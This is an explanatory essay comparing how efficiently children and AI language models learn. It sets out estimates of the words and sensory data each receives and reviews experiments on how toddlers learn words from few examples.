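# Human and machine learning compared: data, brains and general intelligence

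## What does it mean to say that one learner is more efficient than another?

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have long compared how much experience humans and artificial neural networks need in order to learn. Language is a convenient test case, because children and machines both learn it and words are easy to count. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2026) estimates that a child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. By then the child already speaks in sentences. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from trillions of words, and researchers call this difference the data gap. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Frank as saying that training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on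 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator" and not "a kid."

People draw very different conclusions from the apparent gap in efficiency between human and machine learning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses much better learning algorithms than any that engineers have found. He guesses that once somebody finds them, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, though he bases this mainly on his view of how much computation a brain performs. Yarrow Bouchard, on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that something fundamental is missing but concludes that human-level AI is a long way off, since nobody knows how to supply it. An essay on the forum LessWrong rejects the premise both share and attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, considers several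 of the same objections and finds that a huge gap remains.

This dispute is partly about evidence and partly the result of these writers applying the word "efficient" to different things. Byrnes complained in the comments under the essay that it had answered an argument he was not making.

### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) converts between words and tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. The model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what comes out when text goes in. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is too.

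The first and largest stage is pretraining. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually followed, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. These steps repeat across the whole body of text.

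During training, the perplexity of Pythia-160m, a small open model with about 160 million weights, fell from about 63,000 to about 50. Perplexity restates the loss as a number of equally likely options. The starting figure is roughly what guessing at random across the model's vocabulary would give.

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) explains that the steps have to be small because large ones would overwrite what the network had learned earlier and make it generalize worse. Small steps are one reason such networks need so many examples.

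Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, usually comes next. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described the usual procedure to Patel. The model works through a problem in what may be thousands of steps, a grader scores the final answer, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it reaches an answer. Patel adds that the method works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so companies also pay human experts to write worked examples. A model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

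Developers then normally freeze the weights and release the model. It can still learn from the text in a user's prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. According to the LessWrong essay, a current model given one example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly. But the weights don't change, so the model retains nothing of the example once it is gone from the prompt.

### How a brain learns

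A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The strength of each synapse determines how much a pulse from one neuron excites or inhibits the next. Brains learn largely by strengthening some synapses, weakening others, growing new ones and removing old ones. A synapse is therefore the closest thing in a brain to a weight, though the two are only loosely alike.

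Nobody knows how the brain decides which synapses to change. According to the LessWrong essay, it almost certainly does not use the method computers use to calculate weight changes, because that method sends error signals back through a mirror image of the forward connections, in a separate phase, and neuroscientists have found no obvious counterpart in the brain. The brain's connections also never freeze, as a model's do when it is released. Most models learn by predicting the next token in a fixed body of text, while people learn by interacting with others who respond to them. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the main obstacles to using such models as theories of the mind.

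### Equal performance, different amounts of data

Sample efficiency describes how much data a learner needs to reach "any chosen target level of performance", in the words of Botvinick and colleagues. A learner that needs less data is more efficient. We can compare two learners by choosing a task and a level of performance, then dividing the amount of data one needs to reach that level by the amount the other needs.

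How much more efficient one learner is than another depends on the level of performance at which they are compared. Suppose two learners take a grammar test in which they pick the correct sentence from each pair, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Let D be the number of words each learner has received, in millions. Learner A's error rate is 50% divided by the square root of D. Learner B improves more slowly, with an error rate of 50% divided by the fourth root of D.

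| Error rate to reach | Words A needs | Words B needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 million | 16 million | 4 |
| 10% | 25 million | 625 million | 25 |
| 5% | 100 million | 10 billion | 100 |

The same two learning curves can make A four times as efficient as B or a hundred times as efficient, depending on the error rate at which we compare them. If B stopped improving at 8% errors, there would be no ratio at 5%. A single ratio holds across the whole range only if B's curve is A's curve stretched by a constant factor.

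Real children and real models do not appear to fit that special case. Frank analysed parents' vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as the child's age raised to some power. A power of 1 would mean that every hour of listening counts equally, so doubling the age doubles the odds. His estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest implies that doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For GPT-2 models that he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the power was close to 1, and each increase in data by a given factor removed the same share of the loss that could still be removed. Any figure for the child's advantage therefore has to be given for a particular age. The finding comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, and it does not show whether children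 speed up because their brains mature or because the words they know help them learn others.

The comparison also depends on the test. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained small models on the language that individual children heard, found that more data still brought visible gains in grammar but much weaker ones in meaning and knowledge of the world. Even for grammar, researchers usually test children with questions or games, but test models by checking which of two sentences they assign a higher probability. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) concludes that children acquire most of the grammatical phenomena it examined from less data than models do, but it gives no ratio because the tests differ too much. Shah and colleagues warn more generally that a close match between model and human can disappear when the scoring method changes.

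Pythia-160m's score on a test of sentence pairs rose from chance to 74% after about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. That is roughly 2,300 times as many words as a child has met by the age of 13, which is perhaps 100 million. This ratio does not measure relative sample efficiency, because nothing establishes that the model and the 13-year-old had reached the same level, and the larger Pythia-410m scored 80%. *Reading Without a Reader* offers the comparison only to illustrate the order of magnitude.

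Counting words also has a weakness, because two learners can receive the same number of words but very different language, as *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) points out. A model may do well on a test merely because the test's words and constructions were common in its training text.

### Data, computation and energy

A learner can use little data but a lot of computation, or the reverse. Researchers measure computational efficiency by counting the arithmetic operations, rather than the examples, that a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) cites earlier work by Hernandez and Brown that did this for several benchmarks. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text four times lowers the loss almost as much as training once on four times as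 much text. Both take about the same amount of arithmetic, but the first needs a quarter of the data. AI companies have mostly preferred fresh text because it was plentiful.

Other methods need less data but use more computation, for instance by having a system practise on situations it generates itself. People disagree about whether such practice counts as data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that this number would remain an important fact about how the program learns even if almost all of those games could have taken place "in its head". An engineer who is short of real examples can ignore these games, but someone comparing the program with a human player probably should not.

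Learners also differ in how much energy they use, which depends on the hardware. Training a model on an older chip uses more electricity, even when the data and arithmetic are the same.

### Why good assumptions save data

A prior, or inductive bias, is what a learner assumes, or is inclined to assume, before it sees the data. Suppose a learner must tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap has spots. These features can combine in 1,024 ways. If the learner assumes that a single feature marks the poisonous kinds, it has only ten candidates to consider and can find the right one with four well-chosen mushrooms, since each rules out about half of the remaining candidates. If it assumes nothing, it has to see all 1,024 combinations, because knowing whether one is poisonous doesn't help it classify any other.

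If a pair of features together makes a mushroom poisonous, however, the learner with the strong assumption will never learn the rule, no matter how many mushrooms it sees, while the other learner eventually will. Botvinick and colleagues likewise say that strong assumptions speed up learning only if they fit the material. Generic neural networks assume very little, so they can learn almost anything, but they learn slowly.

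Priors can come from evolution, an engineer's design or earlier learning. Someone with a new smartphone learns to use it quickly because they have used other phones. Pretraining does something similar for a language model, so the same network can look very inefficient when it starts from random weights and efficient when it starts from pretrained ones. The LessWrong essay therefore treats sample efficiency as poorly defined until one specifies what the learner already knew.

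### A lifetime, a skill and a fact

A child who sees one dog can then recognize other dogs, but the child has already spent months or years looking at objects and other animals. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026) uses this example to argue that the term "sample efficiency" conflates several different things.

Comparing a whole lifetime with a whole training run means counting everything on both sides. This comparison produces the most dramatic figures, such as Patel's estimate of nearly a million to one. The starting points also differ most here, since a newborn has a brain shaped by evolution and takes in sights, sounds and touch along with words, while a model begins with random weights. Sutskever doubts that pretraining has any true human counterpart. He told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

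Learners can also be compared by how much practice they need to add one new skill to what they already know. Driving is the standard example. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have taken an enormous number of miles to develop. The LessWrong essay objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the physical world. Byrnes accepts this and proposes a fairer test, in which a general-purpose algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car. He argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive that way. If one could, somebody would have done it already, since it would be far easier than what the car companies do now. The essay's author grants that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but also blames the small computers that fit in a car.

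Patel finds the same pattern in office work, where a pretrained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. That may overstate the difference, because current models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, tests such learning directly by having models play the game Earthborne Rangers eight times for practice and then taking the better score from two further games.

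The difference can disappear when there is only one new fact or word to learn. Frank notes that a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A model can use an invented word as soon as the prompt defines it, but it keeps the word only as long as the definition stays in the prompt.

General intelligence can mean competence across the full range of cognitive tasks that people perform. It can also mean speed in learning something new, which broad competence doesn't guarantee. DeepMind's MuZero plays 57 Atari games, but *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* observes that it could not play a 58th if given one.

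## How much data does a child receive, and how much does an AI model receive?

Researchers estimate how much language children hear by recording them in daily life. Many use LENA, an audio recorder that an infant wears all day. Short samples can mislead because the amount of speech an infant hears varies with the hour and the speaker, as *Pitch characteristics of real-world infant-directed speech vary with pragmatic context* notes. Studies such as *When Do Caregivers Talk?* therefore record full days, at home and in day care.

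No research team has recorded an entire childhood, so every lifetime total is an extrapolation. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* used about 4.7 million words of training text from 18 children in BabyView, a collection of home videos filmed from the child's point of view. That averages 260,000 words per child, which the most talkative families would speak in about eight days.

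Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how widely word totals could range. He took a million words a month as a soft upper limit on what the people around a child say. Children who grow up with little speech around them may hear only 100,000 a month. This comes to 6 million to 60 million words by age five, and 30 million to 200 million by age 20. Someone who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in roughly 10 million more words a year, and 10 to 15 years of such reading raises Frank's upper limit to 400 million. Frank used the same monthly range in his 2026 study of accelerating word learning.

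Gilkerson and colleagues, cited in the LessWrong essay, estimated that children up to age four hear a few million adult words a year, which is within Frank's range. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12. The common figure of 100 million words by age 13 is a generous rounding from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters.

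Counts of adult words also leave out speech from other children. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, a study of families in Peru, treats their speech as an important source of language. When children spend their days with siblings and cousins, a count of adult words could greatly underestimate how much speech they hear.

### From tokens to a ratio

Companies that release their models openly often publish the size of the training corpus, the body of text used in pretraining. The LessWrong essay lists figures for four models released in 2024 or 2025: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Many companies keep the number secret. Patel estimates that the most capable models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

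At 1.3 tokens per word, 15 trillion tokens are about 11.5 trillion words, and 40 trillion tokens are about 31 trillion words. For a 13-year-old who has encountered 100 million words, the ratio is 11.5 trillion divided by 100 million, or about 115,000.

| Person | Words met | Ratio, 15 trillion tokens | Ratio, 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million | 5.1 million |
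| Age 5, much speech | 60 million | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Age 13 | 100 million | 115,000 | 310,000 |
| Age 20, much speech | 200 million | 58,000 | 150,000 |
| Age 20, avid reader | 400 million | 29,000 | 77,000 |

Many of the plausible pairings give a ratio between a hundred thousand and a million. The ratio reaches the millions for a five-year-old in a quiet home and falls to tens of thousands for a 20-year-old who has read heavily. The model's count is somewhat too high in every pairing, because tokens include punctuation and part of a corpus is computer code. But even if half of the corpus were code, excluding it would only halve the ratio.

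In 2023 Frank described the gap as three to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He was comparing people with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a corpus of 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had about a trillion. Companies' corpora have since become dozens of times larger, while the amount of language children hear has not changed.

Patel's estimate of nearly a million to one, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares a child who receives a lot of language with a model trained on a very large corpus. He assumes that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour, which makes 200 million by adulthood. That is close to a million words a month, which is in effect Frank's upper limit. He also counts each word as one token, so a ratio of a million requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens. With 20 trillion, which is also within the range he gives, the ratio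 is 100,000.

*Brains over Bots* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics press release about a paper by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, states that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The release doesn't explain where this figure comes from. The figure would fit GPT-3's 500 billion tokens and a child who hears 4.2 million words a year, which is close to what home recordings suggest. If the child instead hears a million words a month, 92,000 years corresponds to about 1.1 trillion words. Either way, the corpus is small by current standards. At 4.2 million words a year, a child would need more than 7 million years to hear as many words as Llama 4 Scout's corpus contains.

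### Adding up what the eyes deliver

Children also see, touch and move, and a count of words misses all of this. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a widely repeated attempt to include vision. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, started from the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain and together contain about 2 million fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years. (People upload that much video to YouTube every 30 minutes.) The total is

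2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

He assumed that the language model received 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The four-year-old had therefore received more than 50 times as much data, and had passed the model's total after about 300 waking hours.

The LessWrong essay corrects several of these inputs. The largest change is to the rate per fibre, which it takes from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006). Koch's team showed guinea-pig retinas films of natural scenes, repeating each film dozens of times, and recorded the pulses of individual cells. They measured the overall variety in each cell's pulses, which limits how much information it could convey, then subtracted the variation between showings of the same film, which must be noise. This left 6 to 13 bits a second per cell, depending on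 the type of cell. The guinea pig's 100,000 or so cells together would send about 875,000 bits a second, and the million cells in a human retina would send roughly 10 million. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with LeCun's figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits.

Both eyes see much the same scene, so the essay then counts the second eye as adding only 20%. Over 12 years, or about 200 million waking seconds, the eyes deliver 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. For the AI model, the essay uses a newer corpus of 40 trillion tokens. A token takes 16 bits to store, but much of any text is predictable from what came before, so the essay assumes that a four-character token carries only about 4 bits of information. The corpus then contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the 12-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much. If each token is counted at its full 16 bits, the eyes have delivered only about 4 times as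 much. The essay's guess is that the other senses might double the child's total.

For a four-year-old, the same method gives a factor of about 4, whereas LeCun had more than 50. LeCun had already lowered his own estimate by then. Slides by LeCun (2025) use 1 byte per fibre, close to the measured rate, and a corpus of 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) repeats the result, 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. He still concludes that the child has seen more, though the two figures are nearly equal. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he described them as about the same at a conference in Paris in the summer of 2026.

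### Why redundancy makes the total uncertain

The factor of 15 favors vision, because the essay removes the predictable part of the text but leaves in most of the predictable part of the images. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for ten minutes learns almost nothing, but at 12 million bits a second receives 7 billion bits. That is equivalent to about 1.4 billion words of text, more than three times what Frank's avid reader encounters by age 20.

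Neighbouring cells in the retina also respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals are partly redundant. Koch and colleagues treated each cell as an independent channel and acknowledged that this ignores the overlap. LeCun concedes that video is redundant but thinks it contains a lot of information about how the world works. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), which estimates that all the senses together supply only 474,000 bits a second, responds that text corpora are redundant too. That is true, but assuming 4 bits per token already removes much of this redundancy.

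Measured rates for single retinal cells differ by a factor of about ten. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, while the studies reviewed in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* range from about 2 in rabbits shown flashing spots to 21 in guinea pigs. Estimates vary far more with where the bits are counted on the path from the eye to behaviour. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that all the senses together take in a billion bits a second, while human behaviour amounts to about 10. Other researchers object that the figure of 10 fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control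 of movement.

The table below multiplies each of these rates by 200 million waking seconds and compares each total with 40 trillion tokens of text.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age 12, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input to all the senses | 1 billion | 1,250 times as much |
| Output of both eyes, from measured cells | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 1.25 times as much |
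| Arrival in the visual cortex | 10,000 | 1/80 as much |
| Deliberate behaviour | 10 | 1/80,000 as much |

Nobody knows which row comes closest to the data a brain learns from. Patel counts tokens instead of bits and estimates a person's sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but he doesn't show his calculation. A hundred billion would be about 280 tokens per waking second. The LessWrong essay's 12 million bits per second are equivalent to 3 million text tokens per second. The choice between these estimates alone determines whether the child receives far less data than the model or somewhat more.

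LeCun compares a child's data only with the text a model trains on. Many current models also learn from images and video, and Byrnes argues that anyone who counts what a child sees must count these too. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

### Learning without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Patel both point out that people who have never received visual data don't struggle to reason or to understand the world. This is evidence against the idea that visual data makes up for a child's shortage of words. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain. Yet he thinks deafblind people and people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense.

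Research on concepts in blind people largely supports him. According to the studies that Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind mostly agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. They differ most on colour, but they still share sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do. They learn much of this from what other people tell them. Speech carries only about 39 bits a second, so a very small stream of data can evidently replace a lot of what people would otherwise learn by sight. In people born blind, part of the visual cortex processes sentences.

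However, blind people's other senses may still deliver plenty of data. An estimate from the 1980s puts touch at a million bits a second, a tenth of its figure for vision, which would make Byrnes's 99% too high. Over 12 years, touch alone would then supply even a deafblind child with 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, slightly more than the information in the text corpus. The estimate may be far too high, though. Xie and Alanwar found no modern figure for touch as a whole, and a single nerve fibre in the hand conveys at most about one bit of information about the force or shape of each contact.

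Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites studies of deafblind people. Helen Keller, the most famous example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after she had already learned from both. Her case shows that a person can do without most of the usual sights and sounds, but not what would happen to someone who could never see or hear.

Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent, but he gives no count of what they take in. A deaf child of signing parents has a complete language to learn from birth, and profoundly deaf signers process sign language in some of the same brain areas that hearing people use for speech. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and some don't encounter a sign language until years after birth, so deafness can cut a child off from language as well as from sound.

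Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until a newly expanded school brought many of them together. They arrived with home signs, the gestures that deaf children develop with their families. Within two cohorts, the pupils turned these into a language with a hierarchical grammar. The innovations came from those who joined before about age ten. This is some of the best evidence that children don't need vast amounts of language input, since these pupils built a grammar that no adult taught them.

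The adults who had learned only the early form of the language as children did worse on false-belief tasks. In a typical task, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. The participant has to predict that the first person will look in the old place. Learners of the language got better at such tasks as they learned more words for mental states, such as "think" and "know", which suggests that at least some of the deficit can be made up. These people also differed in ways other than their exposure to language. Adults who lose their language through brain damage can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds, so language may matter more for developing such abilities than for using them.

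The Nicaraguan signers had normal sight, so they received as many bits through their eyes as anyone else, yet some of them fell behind in understanding other people's beliefs. People born blind receive none of this visual data but grow up surrounded by speech, and their concepts are mostly the same as those of sighted people. Both findings suggest that language contributes far more per bit than vision does. They don't show how much a child needs touch, movement and other people's company, which both groups had. But they make it hard to argue that the volume of what children see makes up for the gap in data between children and AI models. A blind 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words has still received only about 1/300,000 as much language as Llama 4 Scout.

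## How do children learn words and concepts from few examples?

Children hear far less language than AI models are trained on, so they need to learn more from each word. They may be born with some knowledge and drives that help, but psychologists have also found several ways in which children learn a lot from a few examples. Most of the evidence comes from teaching babies and toddlers made-up words, because the experimenter can then control how often a child hears each one.

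### Finding words in a stream of speech

People don't pause between words when they talk, so an infant first has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. According to Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, no sound reliably marks the boundaries, and parents rarely say a word on its own. One clue is which syllables tend to follow one another. In "pretty baby", "ty" follows "pre" more predictably than "ba" follows "ty", because many different words can come after "pretty". Researchers measure this with the transitional probability from a syllable X to a syllable Y:

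transitional probability = number of times Y follows X ÷ number of times X occurs.

In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies can use this clue. They made up four words, including "bidaku" and "padoti", and had a speech synthesizer say each one 45 times in random order. The recording lasted two minutes and had no pauses or changes of pitch. Each syllable within a word was always followed by the same syllable, so the transitional probability was 1. Any of the other three words could come next, so the probability across a word boundary was one third.

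The researchers played this to 24 infants and then tested them with short strings of syllables, repeating each string while the infant kept looking towards a blinking light. The infants listened to the made-up words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Babies who know a sound well tend to listen longer to something new, so the difference suggests the infants recognized the words.

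A second experiment with 24 other infants used a harder comparison. The words were now compared with strings made from the end of one word and the beginning of the next, which the infants had heard, though less often than the words. They again listened longer to these strings than to the words, for 7.60 seconds against 6.77. In 1998 the same researchers ruled out the possibility that infants had only noticed which strings were more frequent. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, they made some words more common than others so that they could compare words and non-words that had occurred equally often.

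Bates and Elman, commenting on the original experiment in *Science*, connected it to artificial neural networks. Researchers already knew that networks could learn the regularities of language from very many imperfect examples, but many doubted that infants had the memory and attention to learn this way. Bates and Elman thought the experiment showed that they did. The infants were doing something similar to what a language model does in pretraining. But the made-up language had only 12 syllables, and a simple program that counted pairs of syllables would have found its four words from the same two minutes of speech. The experiment is therefore evidence that babies learn from statistics, but not that they do so more efficiently than machines.

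The effect is also weaker than its fame suggests. *Quantifying infants' statistical word segmentation* (Black and Bergmann, 2017) combined many experiments and found a small effect in studies modelled on the original, but no statistically significant effect across all studies that used transitional probabilities. Endress (2025) doubts that children memorize words this way. He found that this kind of learning worked mainly in continuous streams of speech and much less in the short chunks that children probably hear in daily life. However, *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* reports that newborns pick up these statistics while asleep, though they retain only the first syllable of each word.

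Aslin and Saffran point out that an infant could in principle track an unlimited number of statistics, most of them useless. They think a child's existing knowledge narrows the choice. A baby who knows no words can only track syllables, but once it knows some words, it can begin to track which ones go together.

### Guessing what a new word means

A child who has picked out a new word still has to find out what it refers to, and there may be dozens of candidates in the room. Comparing several occasions when the word is used helps. Smith and Yu (2013) describe an experiment in which 12- and 14-month-olds saw two unfamiliar objects at a time and heard two unfamiliar words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. But each word always occurred with the same object, so the infants could work out the pairs by comparing occasions. When they later heard one word and saw two objects,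 they looked longer at the correct one.

Children can also work out what a new word refers to by ruling out things whose names they know. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, used this in the most famous experiment on fast mapping, which means forming a rough first idea of a word's meaning after one or a few encounters. During an ordinary nursery school activity, such as setting up for a snack, the teacher asked each of 19 three-year-olds to fetch one of two trays, "the chromium one", not the red one. The chromium tray was olive green, which most of the children would have called green or brown. About a week later, a different adult showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one.

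By the researchers' scoring, 47% of the children answered correctly, compared with 35% of a control group who had never heard the word, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some children showed other signs of having learned something. One child called olive "crum". Eight understood a separate task about which words name colours, and four of those eight said that "chromium" did and that the nonsense word "tearval" did not. Ten weeks later the children met the word twice more. After that, one child could say "chromium", knew that it named a colour and picked the right one, while eight had learned nothing.

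Swingley (2010) notes in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning* that Carey and Bartlett's results bear little resemblance to their experiment's reputation. Later studies got more impressive results partly because they were easier. Researchers tested children sooner, offered only two choices and mostly taught names for objects. Carey and Bartlett wrote as much about the slow process that followed the first encounter with a word as about the encounter itself. During that process, children worked out how the new word fitted with the colour words they knew.

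Children who knew at least nine colour words did no better at learning "chromium" than those who knew four or fewer. Knowing none, however, seems to make a big difference. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Mabel Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children of about the same age who knew none. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" when shown a red object, and 52 to learn "green". Rice then tried to teach them to tell the two apart. Four children still couldn't do it after 1,000 trials, and the others needed 430 on average. A child who learns something about "chromium" from one remark about a tray has already learned, slowly, what colour words are.

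Two-year-olds often forget a word within minutes of guessing its meaning. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, showed children two familiar objects and one new one and asked for the new one by a made-up name, such as "roke". The children chose correctly 69% of the time. Five minutes later, they did no better than chance at picking the object that went with the name from three equally unfamiliar ones. But they remembered some names if the experimenter had also pointed out the object while naming it.

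Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, let some two-year-olds play with new objects for a minute or two before hearing any names. Of the 13 who then guessed the word's meaning correctly, 10 still remembered it after five minutes, compared with about four expected by chance. When children heard the word beforehand instead, only 6 of 18 remembered it. A single naming was apparently enough for most children once they knew the object, but not when they had to learn about the object and its name together.

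Older children retain more. In 1997 Lori Markson and Paul Bloom found that three- and four-year-olds could remember a new object's name a month after learning it. They remembered equally well which object the experimenter had received from an uncle, which suggests that this kind of memory is not specific to words. Kucker and Samuelson consider this an easier test than theirs, because the children had only one named object to remember. In *What does it take to learn a word*, Samuelson and McMurray also attribute word learning to general attention and memory. They say the experience children learn from is richer and more orderly than earlier theorists assumed.

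Hearing a new word can help a child later, even if its meaning is unclear at the time. Swingley describes an experiment by Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher, who showed 28-month-olds a film of two women chatting. Some children heard that Jim was going to "blick the cat", and others heard sentences like "she was blicking". None of them saw the action. A day or two later, the experimenters showed them two scenes and told them to "find blicking". The children who had heard sentences like "blick the cat" looked more at a scene with two participants, and the others looked more at a scene with one. The children had learned part of the verb's meaning from the surrounding words alone, as a language model does.

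### Learning what sort of thing a word can name

If someone calls a blue wooden object a "dax", the word might apply to anything blue, anything wooden or anything with the same shape. By age three, children usually go by shape. This is a good guess, because most of the object names young children learn refer to categories whose members have similar shapes, such as cups and balls.

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught this assumption to toddlers who did not yet have it. Once a week for seven weeks, eight 17-month-olds played in the laboratory with four pairs of objects and heard a made-up name for each pair. The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in colour, material and size. Eight other toddlers had no training.

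In the eighth week the experimenter showed the children one of the training objects, named it and asked for another. They could choose an object that matched it in shape, colour or material. The trained children chose the matching shape 88% of the time and the others 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A week later the researchers repeated the test with new objects and names. The trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for the others, so they had learned something about object names in general.

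They also seem to have learned more words at home. Over eight weeks, the trained children added an average of 41.4 object names to their vocabularies and the untrained children 13.8, according to checklists their parents filled in. The groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned. A second experiment, with 24 more toddlers, helped rule out the possibility that the visits had just encouraged parents to teach more words. Children who played with the same objects without hearing names did not extend new names by shape, nor did children trained on categories based on colour or material. Because each group had only eight children, the size of the effect on vocabulary is very uncertain.

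The experimenter named each of eight objects at least ten times in each of seven sessions, so each child heard at least 560 namings. The toddlers could then extend a new name correctly after hearing it applied to one object, but they had needed hundreds of examples to learn to do this.

The shape bias is a prior that the toddlers learned from experience, and it can mislead. Later experiments found that preschoolers give less weight to shape when they see what an object is for and its function explains why it has those parts.

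### Why three examples can be enough

A single Dalmatian is an example of a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, and nobody tells the child which of these a new word means. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2007 that children solve this problem roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. For each possible meaning that fits all the examples,

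probability of the meaning ∝ prior probability × (1 ÷ size of the category)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples and ∝ means "is proportional to". A meaning that fails to fit any one of the examples gets a probability of zero.

The size of the category matters because the speaker is assumed to choose examples at random from the things the word covers. Suppose "Dalmatian" covers 5 objects in the child's world and "dog" covers 20. The chance that the speaker would pick this particular animal is 1 in 5 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1 in 20 if it means "dog".

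| Dalmatians shown | Chance if the word means "Dalmatian" | Chance if it means "dog" | Evidence for "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 1/400 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 1/8,000 | 64 to 1 |

Suppose a child hears a new word used for three Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. The child can therefore infer that the word means "Dalmatian" without being told that it excludes poodles.

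The prior can still delay the conclusion. Suppose the child thinks at first that a new word is ten times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", because people use words like "dog" more often. After one example, "dog" is still more likely, by 10 to 4, but after three, "Dalmatian" is more likely, by 64 to 10.

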